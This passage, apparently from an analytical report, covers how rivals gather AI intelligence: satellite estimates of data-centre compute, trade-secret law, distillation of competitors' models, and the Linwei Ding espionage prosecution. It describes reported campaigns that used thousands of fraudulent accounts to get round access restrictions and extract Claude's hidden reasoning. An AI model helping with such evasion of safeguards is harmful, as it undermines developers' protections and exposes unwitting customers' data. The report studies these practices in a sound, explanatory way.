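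The Abilene site shows how such an estimate works. Satellite photographs show rows of chillers, large cooling units with 24 fans each, next to the buildings. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the chillers' capacity indicates how much power the chips can draw. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its analysts used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to relate the number and size of fans to cooling capacity. For a Google site in Omaha, the method gave 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch's analysts mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a single building.

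Epoch compared six estimates of the power per building at Abilene, based on photographs, chip numbers and reported power. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. About 103 MW of that reaches the computing equipment, which matches a figure from Crusoe. Across eight such buildings, the computing equipment receives about 824 MW.

An analyst who had only the gas permit would have greatly underestimated the site's power for computing. The turbines on the site can produce 360 MW, according to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners*, but the whole site needs about 1.2 GW and takes the rest from the grid. Treating 360 MW as the total and applying Epoch's usual allowance for cooling and other losses would have given about 257 MW for computing, less than a third of the real figure.

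Epoch converts power to a number of chips by dividing it by the power of one chip and by an allowance for the rest of the server and the network. Abilene's Nvidia Blackwell chips use up to about 1,200 watts each, and the allowance is 1.74. The next steps require the chip's speed, the share of that speed a real training run achieves (typically 30 to 50%) and the length of the run. The table assumes a 40% share and a 90-day run.

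| Step | Calculation | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph to power | Cooling capacity, less an allowance for heat from other equipment | 824 MW for computing | Within 1.4 times the true value in 80% of cases; possibly 2 times out |
| Power to chips | 824 MW ÷ (1,200 W × 1.74) | About 395,000 chips | With the same factor of 1.4, 280,000 to 550,000 |
| Chips to total speed | About 5 × 10^15 operations a second per chip | 2.02 × 10^21 operations a second | Small if the analyst has identified the chip correctly |
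| Speed to training compute | 2.02 × 10^21 × 40% × 90 days | 6.3 × 10^27 operations | 4.7 to 7.9 × 10^27 for 30 to 50%; half as much for a run half as long |

Crusoe disclosed 50,000 chips per building, or 400,000 in all, which is very close to the estimate from the second step. That estimate could easily have been off by a factor of two, because what Nvidia calls a GB200 contains two of the chips that analysts count. The site is equivalent to about 1.02 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that Epoch uses as its standard unit.

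The table's figure of 6.3 × 10^27 operations is more than ten times the compute of Grok 4, which Epoch AI listed as the largest known training run in mid-2026, at about 5 × 10^26. But it assumes that OpenAI devotes every chip on the site to one run for three months. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 for research and development and the rest to serve customers. Denain and Wu estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute went to the final training runs of released models. If Abilene followed both averages, about 5% of its compute would go to final runs. Over a full year, that would be about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, a fifth of the table's figure, possibly divided among several models.

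A photograph therefore gives a fairly good upper limit on what a site can train in a given time, but a poor estimate of what its user actually trains. When estimates of training compute depend mostly on guesses about hardware and training time, Epoch gives them a margin of error of a factor of 31 in either direction.

Start dates were also hard to estimate, because the photographs could not show whether the machines inside a finished building were switched on. On 17 April 2026 Epoch estimated that four of the eight buildings were running. Five days later Oracle, which owns the chips, posted that 200 MW was operational, enough for only two. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* now puts the start of the third and fourth buildings in late May. Even that may be too early, because Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026) cited a Crusoe press release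 as evidence that they were still not online in June. Epoch's power estimate of 103 MW per building was right, however. Oracle told investors in September that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, which is exactly 103 MW per building.

Some facilities are harder to assess from outside. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious external cooling fans, and contracts about who rents which building are often secret. Epoch's estimates for whole companies therefore have wide ranges. It put Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 at between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and OpenAI's at between 1.3 and 2.2 million, so a competitor could not be sure which had more.

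### When a photograph becomes an improper means

In March 1969 an unknown client hired two photographers, Rolfe and Gary Christopher, to photograph a du Pont chemical plant in Beaumont, Texas, from an aeroplane. The plant was unfinished, so the equipment was visible from above. Du Pont sued, saying that a skilled person could use the photographs to work out its secret process for making methanol. The Christophers replied that they had flown in public airspace, had broken no law and owed du Pont no duty of confidence.

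The Fifth Circuit rejected their argument in *E.I. duPont deNemours & Co. v. Christopher* (1970), holding that under Texas law, improper means of acquiring a trade secret include more than trespass, illegal acts and breaches of confidence. Du Pont could have hidden the equipment only by putting an expensive temporary cover over the building site, and the judges did not think the law should require that. *Aerial Photography Is an Improper Means of Acquiring a Trade Secret*, a case note in the St. Mary's Law Journal, stressed that aerial photography is improper when the owner has no reasonable defence against it.

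The ruling has limits. Quimbee's *E.I. DuPont deNemours & Co. v. Christopher* notes that the Christophers had asked the court to dismiss the suit. The judges therefore assumed that du Pont's account was true and did not decide whether the photographs revealed the process. The US Supreme Court later mentioned "even aerial reconnaissance" as a possible improper means in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron*, but that case was not about photography. Half a century after the ruling, only about sixty published opinions had cited it.

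Buying an ordinary satellite image to count a data centre's chillers is probably legally safe. An owner relying on *Christopher* would first have to show that the image revealed a secret. Chillers, substations and generators stay outside after the building is finished, anyone can buy satellite pictures of them, and the owner has often described them in public permit applications. The judges in 1970 were also protecting du Pont from spying it could hardly have expected, whereas a company that builds a data centre today knows that satellites will photograph it.

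Low-flying drones carry more legal risk. A competitor that flew one over an unroofed hall to photograph a new arrangement of servers and cooling pipes would be collecting a technical design during a short period when the owner could not easily cover it, much as the Christophers did. Texas also has a law against using drones to photograph private property for surveillance. Epoch sometimes uses drone video and thermal images, mainly to see which equipment a site uses and whether it is running, and these reveal much less than a picture of an unfinished interior.

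States have agreed to very different rules for watching each other. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that each would check the other's compliance by "national technical means", which include satellites. They promised not to interfere with these means or impede verification through deliberate concealment. The New START treaty of 2010 repeated these promises and expired in February 2026. Du Pont, by contrast, was free to hide its plant and could sue the people who photographed it.

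That protection applied only to the parties and to the weapons each treaty limited. No comparable treaty exists for AI data centres. A state can photograph another's data centres from orbit without permission, because national airspace does not extend into space, but the other state has not promised to leave them uncovered.

### What new employees bring with them

By hiring a rival's employees, a developer can learn things that never appear in a photograph or a paper, such as which experiments the rival abandoned. This information starts to go out of date the day the person leaves. It can also be misleading, since an engineer may know only one part of the work and has an incentive to make it sound important.

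Employees may take their general skill and experience to a new job, but not their employer's trade secrets, even if they memorised them instead of copying a file. In 2008 the Supreme Court of Ohio applied this rule to a client list that a former employee had memorised. Experience is especially hard to separate from trade secrets when the knowledge is of what failed. An engineer who has seen a training method fail cannot forget it, and will steer a new employer away from it without necessarily disclosing anything, which may save a competitor months of failed experiments.

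Some employers use non-compete clauses, which forbid staff to join a rival for a period after they leave. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, has refused to enforce almost all such clauses since 1872, and since 2024 its law has also covered clauses signed in other states. Federal trade secret law also forbids judges to block someone from taking a job merely because of what the person knows. An employer needs evidence that the person has misused a secret or threatens to, so disputes over departing staff tend to be about downloaded files and messages.

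Research suggests that rules on non-compete clauses affect how far knowledge spreads. Almeida and Kogut (1999) traced citations between semiconductor patents and found that engineers who changed firms helped to spread knowledge within Silicon Valley. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) studied Michigan, which began to enforce non-compete clauses in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an older law. Inventors there then changed employers less often, especially those with narrow specialities. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's ban on non-compete clauses helped Silicon Valley to overtake Boston's technology industry. Patents record only what companies choose to publish, so studies that rely on them probably miss much of the knowledge that moves between AI developers.

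Denain and Wu looked for evidence of this spread in companies' spending. If followers learn from the leaders by any route, they should need fewer experiments and put a larger share of their research compute into final training runs. MiniMax put 22.6% into final runs, against 9.6% for OpenAI, as the theory predicts. But Z.ai put in only 12.3%, and MiniMax's share falls to about the same level without its video model, for which the estimate is very uncertain. Three companies are also too few to settle whether the theory is right.

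### Models that outsiders cannot test

Testing a rival's products shows how capable its best model is only if the rival sells that model. In November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models stronger than their public ones. The internal models were reportedly far more capable, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

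Competitors had seen hints of this in mathematics. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased Claude model, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. A proof shows competitors that a model can do at least that much mathematics, but not how well it writes software, how much it costs to run or how often it fails. The companies also chose which results to publish and when.

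Satellite images could not have revealed these models either, because a data centre looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a new model, testing it or answering customers' questions. Models may also stay unreleased for longer. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold models back even at a commercial cost. Competitors would then depend more on new employees and leaks, the sources that bring lawful monitoring closest to trade secret theft.

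## Copying a model's abilities from its answers

A developer that buys access to a rival's model can save the answers and train its own model on them, giving that model some of the rival's abilities. Engineers call this distillation, the model that supplies the answers the teacher, and the model that learns from them the student. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones without objection. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, which three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing in September 2026.

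### How a student learns from a teacher

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) sets out the standard method for models that sort things into classes. Such a model gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. For a photograph of a BMW, the probability of "garbage truck" may be tiny but still many times larger than that of "carrot". The teacher's probabilities therefore show the student which things resemble each other, while an ordinary label contains only the word "BMW".

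Most of these probabilities are too small to affect training much. Hinton and his co-authors therefore divided the logits by a number *T*, the temperature, before converting them:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit for class *i* and q_i is its probability. Suppose the logits for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 3 and 0. At *T* = 1 the probabilities are 99.9%, 0.09% and 0.005%. At *T* = 5 they are 72%, 18% and 10%, so the student has much more to learn from.

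The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, has two parts. *In Teacher We Trust* (2016), a paper on detecting pedestrians, writes it as a sum. With a factor of T² that Hinton and colleagues recommend, it becomes:

L = T² · H(p, q) + λ · H(y, q′)

H is the cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σ p_i log q_i, which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. The first term compares the teacher's probabilities *p* with the student's probabilities *q*, both at temperature *T*. The second term, weighted by λ, compares the correct label *y* with the student's probabilities *q′* at a temperature of 1. The factor T² keeps the two terms in balance when the temperature changes.

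In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities. Another network learned from the large one in the same way, but the researchers removed every 3 from its training examples. After they corrected its tendency to choose 3 too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

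### When the teacher supplies only text

Customers of a commercial language model usually receive text without the full set of probabilities behind it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helps to build open models, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this rules out the original technique. The student instead learns to predict the teacher's answer one token at a time:

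L = −Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here *x* is the question and y_t is the *t*-th token of the teacher's answer. Developers use the same loss to train a model on web pages or books. The student is given the token the teacher chose but not the probabilities of the alternatives, so it learns less from each token than it would with those probabilities.

Answers that include the teacher's reasoning make up for some of that loss. Anthropic called transcripts of its Claude model's reasoning the most valuable data for distillers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Developers often hide such transcripts from customers, partly for that reason. A teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and the grades serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

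Distillation transfers skills that show up in a model's answers, such as writing code or using tools, but not the model's weights. The student model has its own weights and may differ from the teacher in size and design. Distillation also does not transfer the developer's training methods or infrastructure, since a correct proof does not show how the developer cleaned its data or kept thousands of chips running together. A distiller therefore has to collect new answers each time the teacher improves. Users can still ask a model to explain published methods, and Anthropic has accused Alibaba of also using Claude for research on reinforcement learning and model design.

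Lambert writes that training on a strong model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse, for reasons that researchers have to work out case by case. When copying works, the gain can be large. A small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it was trained on 800,000 examples from the company's own best model, according to *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, an Economist article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

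### What the American developers reported

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of collecting its models' hidden reasoning around the time DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI sent the House committee on competition with China a memo describing "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" for taking American capabilities, according to Yusuf Mahmood's testimony to the committee. OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

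Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said that technical records linked some of the accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and senior staff at Moonshot. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

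The later figures are much larger. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* covers a letter Anthropic sent to two senators in June. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) summarises Anthropic's threat report of 10 September.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 | February 2026 |
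| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Part of about 24,000 | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Part of about 24,000 | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million, April to June | 25,000 | June 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million, May to July | Over 3,500 | September 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12 million, 14 days in July | Not given | September 2026 |

The two Alibaba counts probably cover different activity, because the numbers of accounts differ so much, but they overlap in time, so it isn't safe to add them. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much a student model learned. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February, far more than the 20 billion his own team used to fine-tune the open model Olmo 3. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. At the same length per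 exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens.

All these counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused and campaigns for export controls, and outsiders cannot check them. But there is independent evidence of the practice. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers wrote in 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to make training material for smaller models. These projects were open and fairly small, so they are little help in judging whether Anthropic's totals are right.

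Distillation can also expose information about the customers of the company doing it. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. As a result, Anthropic received sensitive information from individuals, multinational companies and people linked to states. This included a request, linked to the Chinese military, for an analysis of closed-circuit television surveillance. If Anthropic is right, the two companies let an American company see what Chinese users were working on.

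### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September the US government also accused Chinese companies of distillation, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's published cost for training V3 misleading, because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

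Some of the details are more specific than anything Anthropic had published. For example, Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop step-by-step reasoning. Other details are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1, so it cannot have helped to train the original R1. The agencies may mean later updates, but the advisory does not explain the discrepancy.

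Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the most disputed example. The agencies say that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, judged from the release dates that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that other researchers had already complained about a lack of evidence when US officials made similar claims in July. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one case of illicit distillation involving its Fable or Mythos models, so somebody had apparently tried, though the data may not have arrived in time to matter.

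The Chinese embassy in Washington denied earlier accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department that distillation was a standard technique. They were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' questions in November. Z.ai did not immediately respond in October, when Anthropic accused it of trying to distil Claude for its GLM-5.3 model.

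### Ordinary use, broken contract, theft or espionage?

Distillation is not in itself illegal, and Chinese officials have a point when they call it standard. American trade secret law allows reverse engineering, and a customer who studies purchased answers to reproduce them is doing something similar. Critics also accuse the American companies of a double standard. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay 1.5 billion dollars to authors who alleged that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026). *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that Western developers distil too, but from human experts. Those experts, however, agreed to sell their answers for training. Thinking Machines, an American developer, also had permission when it openly trained its Inkling model on answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Sequoia Capital's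 *America's Open-Model Paradox* notes that this was legal because Kimi is an open model, and that GPT and Claude offer no equivalent route.

Breach of contract is the easiest claim to make. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to develop competitors, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms are similar. Anthropic also doesn't sell commercial access to Claude in China. But a contract claim is hard to use if the party that accepted the terms was a reseller or used a false name. Companies have been selective about enforcing these terms. Lambert recalls that American academics and small developers worried about them for years, but he knows of no action against any of the smaller ones.

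A single answer from a model hardly qualifies as a trade secret, because the developer sells answers to anyone who pays and customers publish them every day. A lawyer might argue that millions of answers together reveal something no ordinary customer could see. The statute protects compilations, and under the du Pont ruling even a legal way of collecting information can be improper. But the du Pont case differs because the company had never sold photographs of its plant, while an AI developer sells every one of the answers.

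Hidden reasoning is a better candidate for trade secret protection. The developer withholds it, spends money guarding it, and benefits because competitors don't have it. Lying about one's identity to get it could count as misrepresentation, and so as improper means. The defence would reply that the developer never properly protected the secret if a paying customer could make the product print it. The new safeguards Anthropic described in October would help it answer that objection in future cases, though less so for data taken before then.

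In July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for distillation that would "cross the line into IP theft", implying that some distillation does not. Sanctions would let the government punish a company without first proving theft in court. Existing export controls are less useful because they do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune.

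Economic espionage is harder still to prove, because besides proving a trade secret, prosecutors would have to show that the company intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. Beijing's awareness of a campaign doesn't show this. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation in industry but do not instruct companies to distil American models. Particular projects might come closer to meeting the requirement. Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* found that researchers affiliated with the Chinese military and defence industry have published on the subject. For the commercial campaigns, breach of contract fits the public evidence best, and a theft case would probably have to depend on the hidden reasoning.

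### How much of China's progress does it explain?

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimated that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. On his estimate, distillation saves Chinese developers several months, which matters a great deal commercially but does not explain most of their progress. Kyle Chan told the House committee in April that the campaigns "do not fully explain" the progress, and cited original work that American researchers recognise.

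The technical disagreement is about which stage of training matters most. Lambert and the Zyphra researcher say that developers use copied answers mainly early in post-training, to give the student model a starting point for reasoning. Most of the improvement then comes from reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts many problems and training reinforces whatever worked. Another model's answers are poorly suited to this stage, because the student has to learn from its own attempts. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 with reinforcement learning alone, without any starting examples. This worked, though the result was less efficient and somewhat erratic.

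The Economist draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same shift. American developers now use more than half their computing resources for techniques related to reinforcement learning, and their models' answers reflect what the models learned from that training. A distiller gets some of the result without repeating the search. The small DeepSeek model's jump on the mathematics test supports this view, but a small student with a much stronger teacher has the most to gain, so the jump is weaker evidence about a developer trying to match the best models.

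Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that independent Chinese developers such as Moonshot distil because they lack good data, while those inside large technology companies have their own. The essay appeared before Anthropic publicly accused Alibaba, one of those large companies, of distillation, and Anthropic's later figures for Alibaba count against the argument. ByteDance fits the argument better. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not distil, and accepted that it was falling behind as a result. He thought distillation could keep closing the gap with the leader but would make it hard to overtake.

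Anthropic's October safeguards could eventually help show how much Chinese AI development depends on distillation. The company said they had cut the reasoning that distillers extract by 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If distillation is the core of Chinese development, the next Chinese models should be noticeably weaker than expected. By November, Tom's Hardware was reporting that their lag behind American models might grow to nine months. But Washington had also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, so a wider gap would not show which measure had caused it.

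### Why the channel exists

Distillation is possible because developers sell their models' answers to the public. The qualities that make an answer worth paying for also make it useful for training. A developer that restricts access loses some honest customers as well as distillers. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described this trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use. Anthropic may be giving up 5% to 7% of its revenue to restrict distillation, according to The Economist. Lambert expects no leading developer to stop selling direct access to its models soon, because too much of the business depends on it.

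A foreign developer cannot open an account with a national AI programme that sells no access, and would need an insider or a break-in to get even one answer from its model. The same is true of the models that OpenAI and Anthropic keep for internal use, until they release them. A national programme would lose much of this protection if it adapted a commercial model, because rivals could still distil the version on public sale and would miss only what the programme had added.

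## Theft for a rival firm and espionage for a state

American law treats stealing an employer's files for a competitor and stealing them for a foreign government as different crimes, even though the engineer who copies the files does the same thing in both cases. The United States and China agreed on a similar distinction for government hacking in 2015. The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who took AI secrets while planning a company in China, showed how hard it can be to prove whom a thief meant to help.

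### Two offences for one act

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created the offences of economic espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831, reproduced in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Economic espionage*, 2021) and ordinary trade secret theft (*18 U.S.C. § 1832. Theft of trade secrets*). The two sections forbid almost the same acts but differ in the penalty and in what prosecutors must prove about the thief's purpose.

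| | Economic espionage (section 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended beneficiary | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent | Anyone other than the owner |
| Kind of benefit | Any, including strategic or reputational | Economic |
| Harm to the owner | No proof needed | The thief must intend or know that the theft will harm the owner |
| Link to trade | None | The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce |
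| Maximum for a person, per count | 15 years and $5 million | 10 years and $250,000 |
| Maximum fine for an organisation | $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater | $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater |

Economic espionage carries a heavier penalty than ordinary trade secret theft, and Congress raised its maximum fine for individuals tenfold in 2013, according to notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's edition of the U.S. Code. But in some ways it requires less proof. Suppose someone copies model weights so that a foreign intelligence service can look for weaknesses in the model. If nobody profits and the thief does not mean to hurt the developer, this would be difficult to prosecute as ordinary theft but could still be economic espionage.

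In an economic espionage case, the foreign beneficiary is the hard part to prove. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, lists it first among the things the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt. Knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign state is enough, so a thief who only wants money is guilty if he knows that the buyer is a foreign ministry or a state-backed company.

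### What Ding copied, and what he was planning

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023. He first copied their contents into new documents, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google logged file transfers and restricted this material to employees who needed it for their work, but Ding was one of them.

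Prosecutors divided the secrets into seven categories, which covered the internal design of Google's TPU chips, the machines built around them, similar systems for graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The files could have helped a company build a large AI data centre, but not run Google's Gemini models, because they did not include model weights.

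Published figures for the size of the theft vary because they count different things. The first indictment mentioned more than 500 files and the second more than 1,000. The government later counted 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* gives a figure of 2,000 for pages containing trade secrets.

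In June 2022, less than a month after the first uploads, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, offered to make Ding its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent five months in China from October 2022 and took part in meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company.

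Zhisuan joined MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, which gave it capital for a 7% stake. In November 2023 Ding pitched the company to investors in Beijing. A document he circulated a few days later mentioned his experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He also prepared an application to a Shanghai talent plan, one of the schemes through which the Chinese government offers money and other incentives to people who bring knowledge from abroad. In it he promised to help China reach an international level of computing infrastructure.

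Google's monitoring detected a new upload on 2 December 2023, while Ding was in China. He told an investigator that he had wanted evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but didn't mention the files he had uploaded earlier. Later that month he downloaded those earlier files to his own computer, resigned, and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. On 29 December Google learned of his investor pitch, searched its records, and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Camera footage showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge to make him appear to be in the office. The FBI searched his home the day before his flight.

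Google therefore had a record of the main theft for 19 months before anyone connected it with Ding. News of a public pitch in Beijing prompted the search, and a more discreet thief might have left the country before anyone looked.

### Why the judge rejected the espionage verdict

Ding first tried to have the charges dismissed, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored the theft and that he had never disclosed the secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the statute requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure, as Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reported. An internal memo about offering Zhisuan's services to public universities and city governments was enough to send the case to trial. But Chhabria doubted the government's arguments based on Ding's knowledge of Chinese AI policy and his wish to advance it. Prosecutors had to show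 that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government, not just China as a country or himself.

At the trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyers disputed his intent and argued that the documents were not trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. The jury deliberated for three hours and convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, one count of each for every category of secret, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The evidence included plans to help two state-controlled bodies with an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

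Chhabria refused in June to order a new trial but postponed his decision on the question of foreign benefit, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). He was concerned that the charged thefts ended in April 2023, while the government's evidence that Ding wanted to work with state bodies came from that September or later. Every example in the indictment's section on benefiting the Chinese government dates from November or December. Chhabria said at a hearing that he found it very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October.

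The prosecutors answered that Ding might have planned to work with state bodies from the beginning, in May 2022. They also argued that the December 2023 download, made when his interest in state customers was clear, was part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria replied that the theft was complete by April, and that nobody had told the jury the December download was itself a theft.

On 20 August 2026 the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and upheld the seven theft counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He called the case a rare one in which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence on one element (Miller, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, 2026).

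The acquittal leaves open whether, by the end of 2023, Ding meant to help the Chinese state. His lawyer said the government could have fixed its case with a few sentences about the December download. Other prosecutors can learn from that, but many thieves probably copy files first and look for a buyer later. An engineer who takes files in case they prove useful may have no beneficiary in mind, and the espionage charge would then have to depend on what the engineer did with them afterwards.

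### The sentence, two appeals and the sanctions

Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison, according to *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026). Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a year less one day, followed by two years of supervised release. Chhabria rejected the standard range of zero to six months as too lenient, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Federal guidelines base that range largely on the victim's financial loss, so a range this low suggests that the court attributed little measurable loss to the theft, which left Google still in possession of its files.

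Chhabria also imposed a fine and ordered more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* puts the fine at $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts it at $2,500. The judge's descriptions of the crime are also hard to reconcile. In his acquittal order, according to Atkins (2026), he called the conduct "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", but at sentencing he spoke of a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

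Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, was sentenced to 18 months in prison in 2020 for stealing one trade secret before he went to work for Uber. No foreign state was involved. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the judge called it the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen. President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021.

The Justice Department has appealed Ding's acquittal. It can do so because the jury had already convicted him, so the appeals court can restore the verdict without a second trial if it disagrees with Chhabria. Ding is appealing his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

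On 19 October the State Department also imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Zhisuan, as well as on MiraclePlus and three entities linked to it. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which requires a significant theft of trade secrets and a serious threat to American security or the economy, but does not require intent to benefit a foreign government. The act covers only thefts since it became law on 5 January 2023, so it does not cover the first seven months of Ding's copying. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said that the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

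### The China Initiative and the charge of overreach

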